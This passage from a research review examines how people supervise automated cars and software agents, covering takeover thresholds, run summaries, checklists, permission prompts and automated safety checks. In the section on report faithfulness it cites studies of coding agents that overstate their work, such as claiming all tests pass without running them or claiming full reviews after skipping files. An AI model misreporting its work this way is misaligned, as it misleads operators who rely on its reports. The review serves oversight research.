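and p is the overall share of errors, here 10%. This is the rule p > c/L again, except that the operator now updates p after looking at the road. For an error cost of 100, β is about 0.47. If group B followed that rule with its present sensitivity, it would catch about 90% of errors with false alarms at about 39% of safe moments, and its loss would fall from 4.75 to about 3.2. Group A is already close to its own best, about 4.0. Telling people in group B how bad a crash is might be enough to move their threshold, while group A needs to learn more about the agent.

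The model also predicts how the groups would do in an experiment like that of Menkes and colleagues. When people choose between one dangerous and one safe scene, their threshold for taking over has no effect, and the share of correct choices depends only on d′. Group A would get about 78% right and group B about 86%. This score isolates what people have learned, but it would rank group B first however harmful a crash was, and it would not show that group A takes over in two out of every five safe moments.

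People can appear to supervise an agent better when they have only lowered their threshold for stepping in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent that operated websites containing manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation than people doing the task themselves. But when asked whether they had seen anything manipulative, 66% said no, compared with 59% of those working alone. They avoided the traps largely by ending the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling down through the terms and conditions. An operator who does this also stops many runs that were going well. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that two AI systems can lead to equally good decisions overall but leave their users with different thresholds.

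### Drivers who could take over at any time

Studies of driver training have gone further than studies of policy summaries in letting people act. In *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi and Roberts (2020) put 36 people in a driving simulator built around a real car. The simulated car stayed in its lane and kept its following distance by itself, and drivers could take control whenever they liked. Seven of the ten drives contained a hazard the automation might not handle, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, and the other three contained none.

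Before driving, one group read the relevant parts of an owner's manual and answered questions about them. A placebo group learned about unrelated features such as parking sensors. The third group practised on a computer with 14 short sequences of pictures taken from the driver's seat. Half of the sequences called for a takeover, and participants clicked a button to show when they would take over. If they got it wrong, the program explained the mistake and let them try again.

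The practised group took over successfully in about 92% of the dangerous drives, compared with 27% for the manual group and 24% for the placebo group (p < 0.001 for the effect of training). Nobody in the practised group took over in the safe drives. A false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so the usual correction adds half a takeover to the count and one to the number of drives. With this correction, and assuming the three groups were equal in size, the practised group's d′ is about 3.6, a very large value.

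The safe drives contained no hazards, however, so a driver who took over at the sight of any hazard would have got a perfect score. The example car handles most hazards well, so its operator has to judge which ones require a takeover, for example by telling a lorry in the left lane from one in the second lane. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors people have to find. A driving test could do the same by including alarming scenes that the automation handles correctly.

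Several of the test drives, including those with the construction zone and the oversized truck, closely resembled the practice scenes. The trained group also practised deciding whether to take over and got feedback, so the result doesn't show that watching clips would work as well. The practice may well be what matters, in which case a policy summary should stop before the agent acts and make the viewer decide.

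The manual's failure is less surprising. An earlier study by Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, *Should I take over?*, also found that information from a user manual did not appear to help drivers decide when to rely on a partially automated car.

The wording of the text may affect whether people intervene safely. *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers* (Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki, 2020) compared two ways of describing a simulated car's limits. Some drivers learned what the system couldn't do, such as recognise static objects on the road, while others learned what the situation would look like, such as a highway lane closed by objects. The study had four conditions with 24 people in each, because it also varied whether drivers were told explicitly that the car might fail to alert them. Drivers who had learned what the situation would look like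 intervened safely 95% of the time, compared with 88% for those who had learned what the system couldn't do. This gives some support to the idea that an operator needs to know what the road will look like as well as what is wrong with the car.

Zhou and colleagues tested some failures that the instructions did not mention, including heavy snow, faded lane markings and a lane blocked by a stopped car. A driver who knows that the system needs to see the lane markings could in principle work out that snow is a problem, which is harder for a driver who has only heard about fog. The overall averages combine these new failures with the explained ones, so they don't show which kind of description generalises better.

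Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, taught drivers about the automation's limits during the drive. Their simulated car asked the driver to take over in thick fog and on sharp curves. One group of 15 heard only "take over", another also heard the cause, and a third heard the cause and then, after switching the automation back on, an explanation of the limit, such as not being able to recognise lanes when visibility is below 40 metres. When the car later failed to ask, most drivers in the third group took over anyway, and that group had fewer collisions than the others. Matsuo and colleagues taught drivers during the drive partly because earlier studies had found that drivers soon forget what they learned beforehand, which could also happen with five clips watched in a showroom.

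### When overriding the agent has a price

Unlike the studies above, *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) gave takeovers the kind of downside that the threshold rule assumes. Sixty people played a game in which each flew one aircraft and a program flew another, and the pair had to identify targets and weapons without being shot down. A player could override the program at any time and steer its aircraft by hand, but this took time away from flying her own.

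Twenty players first read a six-page description of the program's decision-making, strengths and weaknesses. Another twenty had a practice round with the program, and the rest had neither. Those who had read the description spent more time overriding the program than the other groups did (p = 0.031) and left it in automatic mode for less time (p = 0.025).

The description made no significant difference to the results. The average score per round was 1,287 with the description, 1,295 with the practice round and 1,275 with neither. People who read the description gave the dangerous work to the program, whose aircraft could take more damage. This reliably produced about 1,300 points, but the highest scores went to players who took some risks themselves. Across all the groups, seven people were so preoccupied with steering the program's aircraft that they neglected their own, and some of them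 failed the round.

With only 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The program also had no planted fault, so no single discovery, like the left lane, could have made a large difference. Still, a researcher who counted only overrides would have reported a clear effect of the description without learning that the teams were no better off.

### A stronger experiment

The example car could go into an experiment that puts these pieces together. It would need at least four groups:

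- people who learn only how often the car crashes;
- people who watch five random clips;
- people who watch five selected clips;
- people who read one sentence saying that the car speeds up in the left lane whatever is ahead of it.

Comparison with the crash-rate group would show whether a summary helps at all, and comparison with the random clips would show whether selecting clips adds anything. The sentence tells people the answer, so if those who have read it still fail to take over, the problem is their attention or their willingness to act, and choosing different clips won't solve it.

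Participants would then supervise the car in a simulator for perhaps an hour, taking over whenever they liked and driving for at least ten seconds each time. Some drives should contain no failure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated drive included a silent failure that steered the car towards a motorcycle. This is a good way to study how people respond to a failure, but drivers may come to expect one and be more alert than on an ordinary commute. Liu and He's *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) also used silent failures, in a simulator study with 48 drivers that compared displays giving information about the road. The displays that most improved drivers' awareness of the situation were not the ones that most improved their trust, which is another reason to measure what drivers do.

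It matters that tests have people actually control the agent after taking over, because people make mistakes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised simulated robots and corrected them when they judged it necessary. Their corrections were often worse than what the fully trained robot would have done. A test that recorded only clicks on a "take over" button would have counted all of these corrections as successes.

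Participants' earnings should depend on their decisions. They might start with a bonus and lose 5 cents for each takeover and a dollar for each crash, so that taking over is worthwhile when the chance of a crash is above 5%. Another group could lose 25 cents for each takeover, which raises that threshold to 25%. In the earlier example the car crashed in 16% of its encounters in the left lane, so the first group should take over there and the second should not. If both groups take over there equally often, they have learned where the car is dangerous but not how dangerous it is.

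The car should also have a fault that none of the clips shows, such as ignoring vehicles that join from a slip road. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, warn that even the most informative examples of an agent's behaviour in training may reveal little about what it will do under changed conditions. A summary could do harm if people who have been warned about the left lane relax everywhere else. Researchers should check whether those people miss the slip-road failures more often than people who have seen no summary.

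The outcome should be the total loss of the operator and the car together, compared with the car driving alone and the person driving alone. Luck makes this hard to measure. Suppose each participant goes through 50 encounters and the car, left alone, crashes in 4% of them. The average is then two crashes per participant, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. At a loss of 100 per crash, the standard deviation of the loss is about 140, roughly the same as the full benefit of knowing about the left lane (50 × 2.75). An experiment with 80 people per group would easily detect the full benefit, but it could miss the effect of a summary that achieved only a tenth of it.

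Replaying the drives would remove much of the luck. The simulator could save the state at each takeover, let the car continue from there many times with slightly different traffic, and compare the average result with what the driver achieved. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) similarly compares the progress of robots exploring an area after a person intervened with their progress in closely matched moments when they carried on alone. The intervention added 7.7 square metres (95% interval 6.5 to 9.0).

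*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this kind of scoring to test supervisors of software agents. A supervisor watches a recorded run in an online shop's back office and may replace one action, such as a refund, before it happens. The original agent then continues from that point five times. The score is the agent's success rate in those continuations minus its success rate when it repeats its original action from the same point, less 5 percentage points for each intervention. This makes c/L 5%, as with the car. Of the 87 runs, 25 were heading for success, so the test also covers needless interventions.

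The supervisors in that test were language models, so the scores don't measure how well people supervise, but two of the results matter for an experiment with drivers. First, the model that was weakest at live supervision was among the best at the easier task of explaining failures afterwards, so a good explanation did not guarantee a good intervention. Second, the successful runs came mostly from the most capable agent, which had produced none of the failing ones, so a supervisor could have judged a run by the agent's style without looking for mistakes. A driving experiment would have the same problem if the dangerous scenes were busier or darker than the safe ones, because people could take over whenever traffic was heavy and appear to have understood the car.

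## Summaries of a software agent's run

The example car meets the same few situations every day, so five clips can prepare its operator for most of them. A software agent may compare museum prices in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon, and watching it do one task reveals little about how it will do the other. Its operator therefore relies more on run summaries, which condense text, code and screenshots. She often reads them after time away from the screen.

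In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of respondents reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for the same study skipped the agent's written reasoning because there was too much of it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with developers, found that reviewing work afterwards was the most visible part of their oversight, although they also monitored and steered agents.

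An operator who comes back while the agent is still working must decide, much as the driver does, whether to let it continue or to halt it and take over. If the run has finished, she can only accept the result or redo the work, and it is too late to stop any email the agent shouldn't have sent.

### What Magentic-UI displays

Magentic-UI is a research interface for an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and works with files. Before acting, the agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user can edit this plan, and the interface tracks progress by counting the steps completed.

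During the run, one panel shows the task, the plan and a description of every action with the reason for it. The user can collapse a step of the plan, which replaces its actions with a short summary. Another panel shows the browser live, and the user can take over the browser at any point. This panel also stores screenshots taken at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The agent asks for approval before doing anything irreversible. When it finishes, it adds a final answer with a summary of how it reached that answer.

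The user can read the run at several levels of detail, from a count of steps to every click. The count shows only how far the agent has got, so she has to open the right step to find out that something went wrong in it.

### The missing fries

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this interface, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. People could change the plan, take over the browser and try again.

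Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together failed in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

The failure with the pizza is the most instructive because the log itself was wrong. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded that the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the mistake, which the participant could have found only by looking at the cart.

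In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Some of these errors depend on what the user wants. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted different calculations: the average price, the highest, or weekends only. An agent that picks one without telling the user may be right for one user and wrong for another.

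### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter accounts of a run, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements that the answer has to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

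Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, reviewed finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, and for some tasks that reply counted as right.

| Design | Wrong answers spotted | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
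| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification's large apparent advantage comes from a small sample, since the percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Each design also had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the errors in the specification's tasks may simply have been the easiest to spot.

People also spent the most time on the specification. They returned to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some found a list of requirements confusing without an account of what the agent had done. The extra time in the trace may explain part of the higher accuracy.

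### A checklist linked to the full trace

The third study used 12 new participants and a balanced design. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to Magentic-UI's ordinary display and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Each participant judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

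The last column of the table gives the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, with its 95% interval.

| Measure | Ordinary display | With checklist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

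These intervals are very wide. The checklist could have reduced accuracy by half a standard deviation or raised it by almost a whole one. The time saving may be due to chance, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

The published averages imply that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display but not with the checklist. By the same averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. In the terms used for takeovers, the hit rate stayed at 54% while the false-alarm rate fell from 8% to zero. The checklist may have spared people some needless work, but they missed just as many errors with it and were more confident about the ones they missed.

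Accuracy may have been similar partly because participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. An operator with less patience would depend more on the display, whether it helped or misled them.

### How a sound plan and a green check mark hide a mistake

People in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often gave the agent's process as their reason. One wrote that it looked "quite reasonable". For the aquarium, a reasonable process is to find the daily prices, find the price of the passes, multiply by four visits and compare. A flowchart of the faulty run would show those steps. In one of them, the agent used a youth price it had made up, and checking that the steps make sense can't reveal that error.

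In the third study, people often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. An answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, for example if it uses an invented price.

A green check mark can add to the problem when it appears beside a requirement the agent hasn't met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the checklists from the trace, the agent's own account of the run, as a program that read only the trace would. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they marked it as met. A checklist for the faulty pizza order would therefore have shown a green check mark beside "all three items are in the cart".

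A check mark based on the log may leave the chance of failure above the threshold for taking over. Suppose an agent fails to meet a requirement in 10% of runs, and the log wrongly records success in half of those. The checklist then shows a check mark in 95% of runs, and 5.3% of those runs are failures (0.05/0.95), which is above the 5% threshold used for the car. If a separate program instead opens the cart and counts the items, and misses only one failure in ten, a check mark from it would lower the chance of failure to 1.1% (0.01/0.91).

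People also give too much weight to checks whose limits they know. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Each task had automatic checks, and the instructions said these covered only basic functions. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. People fixed the defect in 28 of them. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

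Participants readily found defects that made the checks fail, but this did not make them suspicious for long. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

Time spent was a better sign of careful checking than confidence was. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

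### Assumptions and information the agent didn't find

A chronological log is a poor place to look for things the agent didn't do. The specification has room for them. For the aquarium task, it might contain these entries:

- Requirement: the total covers two adults, two children and four visits. Met.
- Requirement: the youth price comes from the aquarium's website. Not found, so the agent used an estimate.
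- Assumption: the family does not live in Washington State.
- Assumption: all four visits are on days with the same price.

A parent who lives in Seattle can see in a few seconds that the third entry is wrong, without opening a screenshot. Only she can catch the error, because neither the agent nor an automatic checker knows where she lives. The second entry shows her which figure to look up. In a paragraph that presented the final saving confidently, that estimate would not stand out from the other numbers.

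Participants in both of the later studies praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. One said that only the specification showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs gave an impression of confidence. But such a list is useful only if it is reasonably complete. When it was short or empty, two people in the third study suspected that something was missing.

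The researchers wrote these lists by hand after studying the runs. To write them, a program would have to recognise choices that the agent may never have described as choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether a monitoring program can find important choices that the user never heard about and point to the evidence for them in the record.

Another limit is the age of the models. The second study used runs by GPT-4o and the third runs by GPT-5, and much stronger models have since replaced both. A newer agent would probably find the youth price more often, so some of these errors may be disappearing. It would still have to ask which days the family prefers.

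### Summaries read while the agent works

In the second and third studies, the agent had already finished, so nobody could halt it. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a summary that people read during the run. The MUSE system monitors a data-analysis agent and divides the agent's log into stages, such as cleaning the data or training a model. For each stage, the user can choose between five levels of detail: a title, a short account, a list of sub-steps, the detailed actions, and the raw record. The system also flags any stage that looks suspicious and suggests ways to correct it.

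Fifteen people, in three groups of five, did two tasks each. One group had only the raw log. The second had summaries modelled on an earlier tool, DiLLS, which describe the agent's activities in three layers. This group also got warnings, found by the same method as in MUSE, but had to work out the corrections themselves. The third group used MUSE.

| | Raw log | DiLLS-style summary | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
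| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings resolved per person | no warnings | 0.8 | 2.8 |

People worked significantly faster with MUSE than with the raw log (p = 0.035), but not significantly faster than with DiLLS (p = 0.875). MUSE users were the most confident in their results. They succeeded no more often than DiLLS users, but they resolved significantly more warnings (p = 0.012). This suggests that people are more likely to act on a warning when it comes with a suggested correction and a button to apply it.

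People asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about how the agent had tested its model, but only two in response to warnings about what the data meant. Yet the most common warning, 56% of the total, was that the agent had made an unverified assumption about how the data was organised. These warnings are similar to the assumptions in the specification, and they require the user to know something about the data.

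The study had five people per group, so it gives only a rough idea of the benefit. Both tools also combined summaries with warnings, so the summaries alone may not explain the improvement over the raw log.

The main weakness of MUSE for halting an agent is that it summarizes a stage only when the agent marks that stage as complete. Chen and colleagues imagine a sales manager who learns from a warning that the agent has deleted every row with a missing value. By then, the agent has started the next stage. This does little harm in data analysis, because the agent can restore the rows and run the stage again. If the agent had been sending refunds to customers, the warning would have come too late to stop them. The user can ask MUSE questions during a stage, but she has to suspect a problem first.

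Other displays have done well in tests on recorded runs. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) showed 20 people parts of ten coding sessions, either as the agent's ordinary log or as a visual trace from a tool called VibeTrace. The results favoured the visual trace for understanding what the agent had done and for locating errors. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested another interface for long runs by asking eight people questions about two recorded runs. With the interface, they found what the agent had produced 74 seconds faster than with a comparison dashboard (p = 0.023), and how it had spent its time 59 seconds faster (p = 0.008). A quick answer matters to someone deciding whether to halt an agent, but participants in both tests knew which question they had to answer, while an operator returning to a run has to think of the question herself.

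### How well reports match the record

A quick, clear display can still describe the run inaccurately. Coding agents usually write their own final reports, and several 2026 studies have compared these reports with the record of what the agents did.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions by real developers. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median agent's report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A report that covered everything would be as long as the log, so low coverage is not a fault in itself. But reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an operator can't treat an incomplete report as a warning sign.

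They also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They sorted the steps in the plan, the log and the report into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Then they calculated

repair index = (share of the report that matches the plan) − (share of the report that matches the log)

where matching actions have to appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It actually reads, edits, reads again and edits again, then reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests. All of the report matches the plan and two thirds of it match the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

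The index tended to be higher in sessions where the agent had departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55). If reports do drift in this way, they mislead most when the agent has improvised, which is when an operator most needs to know what it did. However, the formula itself produces part of this correlation. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index can't be above zero. Better evidence of drift is that the index was mostly positive in the sessions with the greatest departures.

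The study also contains clear cases of false reporting. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the text of the test files, not run them.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the preceding record and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Their sample also comes from SWE-chat, which contains logs that developers chose to share, so the rate may be different elsewhere.

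They then sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. Often it had done real work but claimed too much for it:

- One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent them to the wrong place.
- Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version.
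- A third tested a plugin in isolation for 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next attempt.

In these cases, a reader who asked for evidence would have received a genuine test result, but she would have had to notice that it supported a different claim.

These errors took up users' time. When a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer activity, although the median time was 5.6 minutes.

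Newer models still make such claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, by asking them to review sets of files and report how they did it. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent gave a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

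Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models were no more likely to disclose what they had skipped. The exact rates apply only to demanding reviews, because the researchers made the tasks laborious after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

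### Checking the report automatically

An ordinary program can prevent some of these errors. Smyth and colleagues found the unread files by comparing the agent's tool calls with the list of files, without using a language model. A program could use the same comparison to put a line such as "opened 31 of 48 files" at the top of every report and update it during the run. An operator who saw the number stop rising while the agent began to write its conclusions would have a good reason to halt the agent.

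Claims about results are harder to check. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the record, guided by their list of common errors. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When they simply asked the same model to find such claims, it found only 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from excessive strictness. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it.

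A weaker checker can accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims that simple rules couldn't settle, then judged 99 of them by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted only 36%. If a checker like this filled in the specification, many of its green check marks would be wrong.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) tries to improve accounts of an agent's run by first converting the trace into a structured step-by-step report and then having a language model turn that report into prose. The hypothesis is that the resulting account will be more faithful than one a model writes directly from the trace.

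All these methods compare the report with a record, so they depend on what the record contains. FaithDetector could catch a report of three items in the cart if the trace showed only two. In the pizza run, the log had the wrong number, and a checker that read only the log would have approved the order. To catch that error, the checker needs the screenshot of the cart or, better still, access to the cart.

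## When operators step in and how much time they have

An accurate summary helps only if the operator reads it in time to change the outcome. Recent data from a web-browsing agent and a coding agent show when people step in and why.

### Why people interrupt a web agent

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using a web-browsing agent. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten tasks of their own choice. They could pause the agent, do some steps by hand and give control back. The 400 recorded runs form a dataset called CowCorpus.

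The agent took most of the steps. On average, the person took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a run on the set tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on people's own tasks.

Some interruptions corrected plain errors, as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Others were about preferences, since someone who asks for toothpaste may not think to mention the brand until she sees the agent picking the wrong one. People also helped the agent past obstacles such as captchas and drop-down menus, and some took over before anything had gone wrong because an earlier attempt at the same task had failed.

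A policy summary could prepare users for the captchas and menus, which come up in many tasks, but not for the toothpaste. For that, the user needs a run summary that lists the agent's assumptions while she can still change them.

Guo and colleagues then sorted the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late they did it and whether they handed control back.

| Pattern | How often they step in | When | What they do afterwards |
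|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | Let the agent finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently hand control back |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes hand control back |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Usually finish the task themselves |

These people differ in their takeover horizon as well as in how readily they step in. A collaborative user needs to know what the agent will do when it resumes, while someone who finishes the task alone needs to know exactly how far it got. The boundaries between the groups are less certain, because the researchers set the number of groups to four and had only about five people for each. The pattern alone also doesn't show who supervises well, because leaving the agent alone is sensible only if the agent is reliable.

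### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on a much larger group, the users of the company's coding agent Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

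Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. A possible explanation for these trends is that new users check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem.

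Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. It acknowledges that these users may give the agent harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. About a fifth happened because the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step herself or had changed her mind about the task. The data don't show how many errors people missed.

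The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and most turns are too short for users to leave while the agent works. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Users who come back to a run that long need something to direct them to the part that matters.

### Fixed checkpoints and automatic checks

The simplest method is to stop the agent at fixed points and ask for approval. How often people approve seems to depend heavily on what the agent asks about. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of proposed plans. This gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because a plan gives them more to disagree with and most single commands are harmless. Still, the plan is a good point at which to ask for a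 decision, because it is a short summary that arrives before the agent has done anything.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in the session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

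The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would therefore have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, but each person would have been interrupted dozens of times.

Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so approving a bad command did them no harm. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for either side, which makes it hard to separate poor judgement from a reluctance to refuse. If the testers refused ordinary requests as rarely as real users do (3%), and all those refusals were needless, their sensitivity d′ would be about 0.8 and their response threshold about 1.5. That would mean they could partly tell dangerous commands from safe ones but rarely acted on the difference.

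In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks something, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its similar check interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of the chats that use it.

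Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Some products use a "watch mode" instead, in which the agent works on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, only while the user supervises it directly. Feng and colleagues point out that requiring users to watch doesn't make them pay attention, and that triggering the mode too often interrupts their work. A watch mode would probably work better if it also showed them what to check, such as the payee and the amount.

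### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also ask for help. Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and Anthropic found that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. Questions like these could have caught the toothpaste problem. But Anthropic notes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

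*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* tested help requests with 20 people supervising a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. They could place waypoints to guide the robot when it got stuck. They also had to check the objects it reported seeing, so they couldn't watch its route all the time.

Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot sent no alerts requesting help. In another, it sent one whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. In the remaining session, it used a rule learned from 134 simulated missions. This rule estimates how much progress the robot will make alone and how much a person's help would add, and tends to send an alert when the first estimate is low and the second is high.

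| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The learned rule led to 14% more explored area than the fixed rule and about a third fewer alerts. The differences in area, number of alerts and workload were significant. Recovery was not significantly faster (p = 0.056), and people didn't trust the robot more or find the alerts more useful. The results are good evidence that choosing the right moment matters, because the people and the robot were the same in all three conditions.

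A stuck robot is an easy case, however, because it does no harm while it waits and its lack of progress is easy to measure. The example car, by contrast, is covering ground quickly as it accelerates towards a lorry in the left lane, so a rule that measured progress would not send an alert. Requests for help work when the agent has some sign that it is in difficulty. When the agent is confident but mistaken, the operator needs another source of warning, such as a policy summary or a separate check.

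### Predicting when a user would step in

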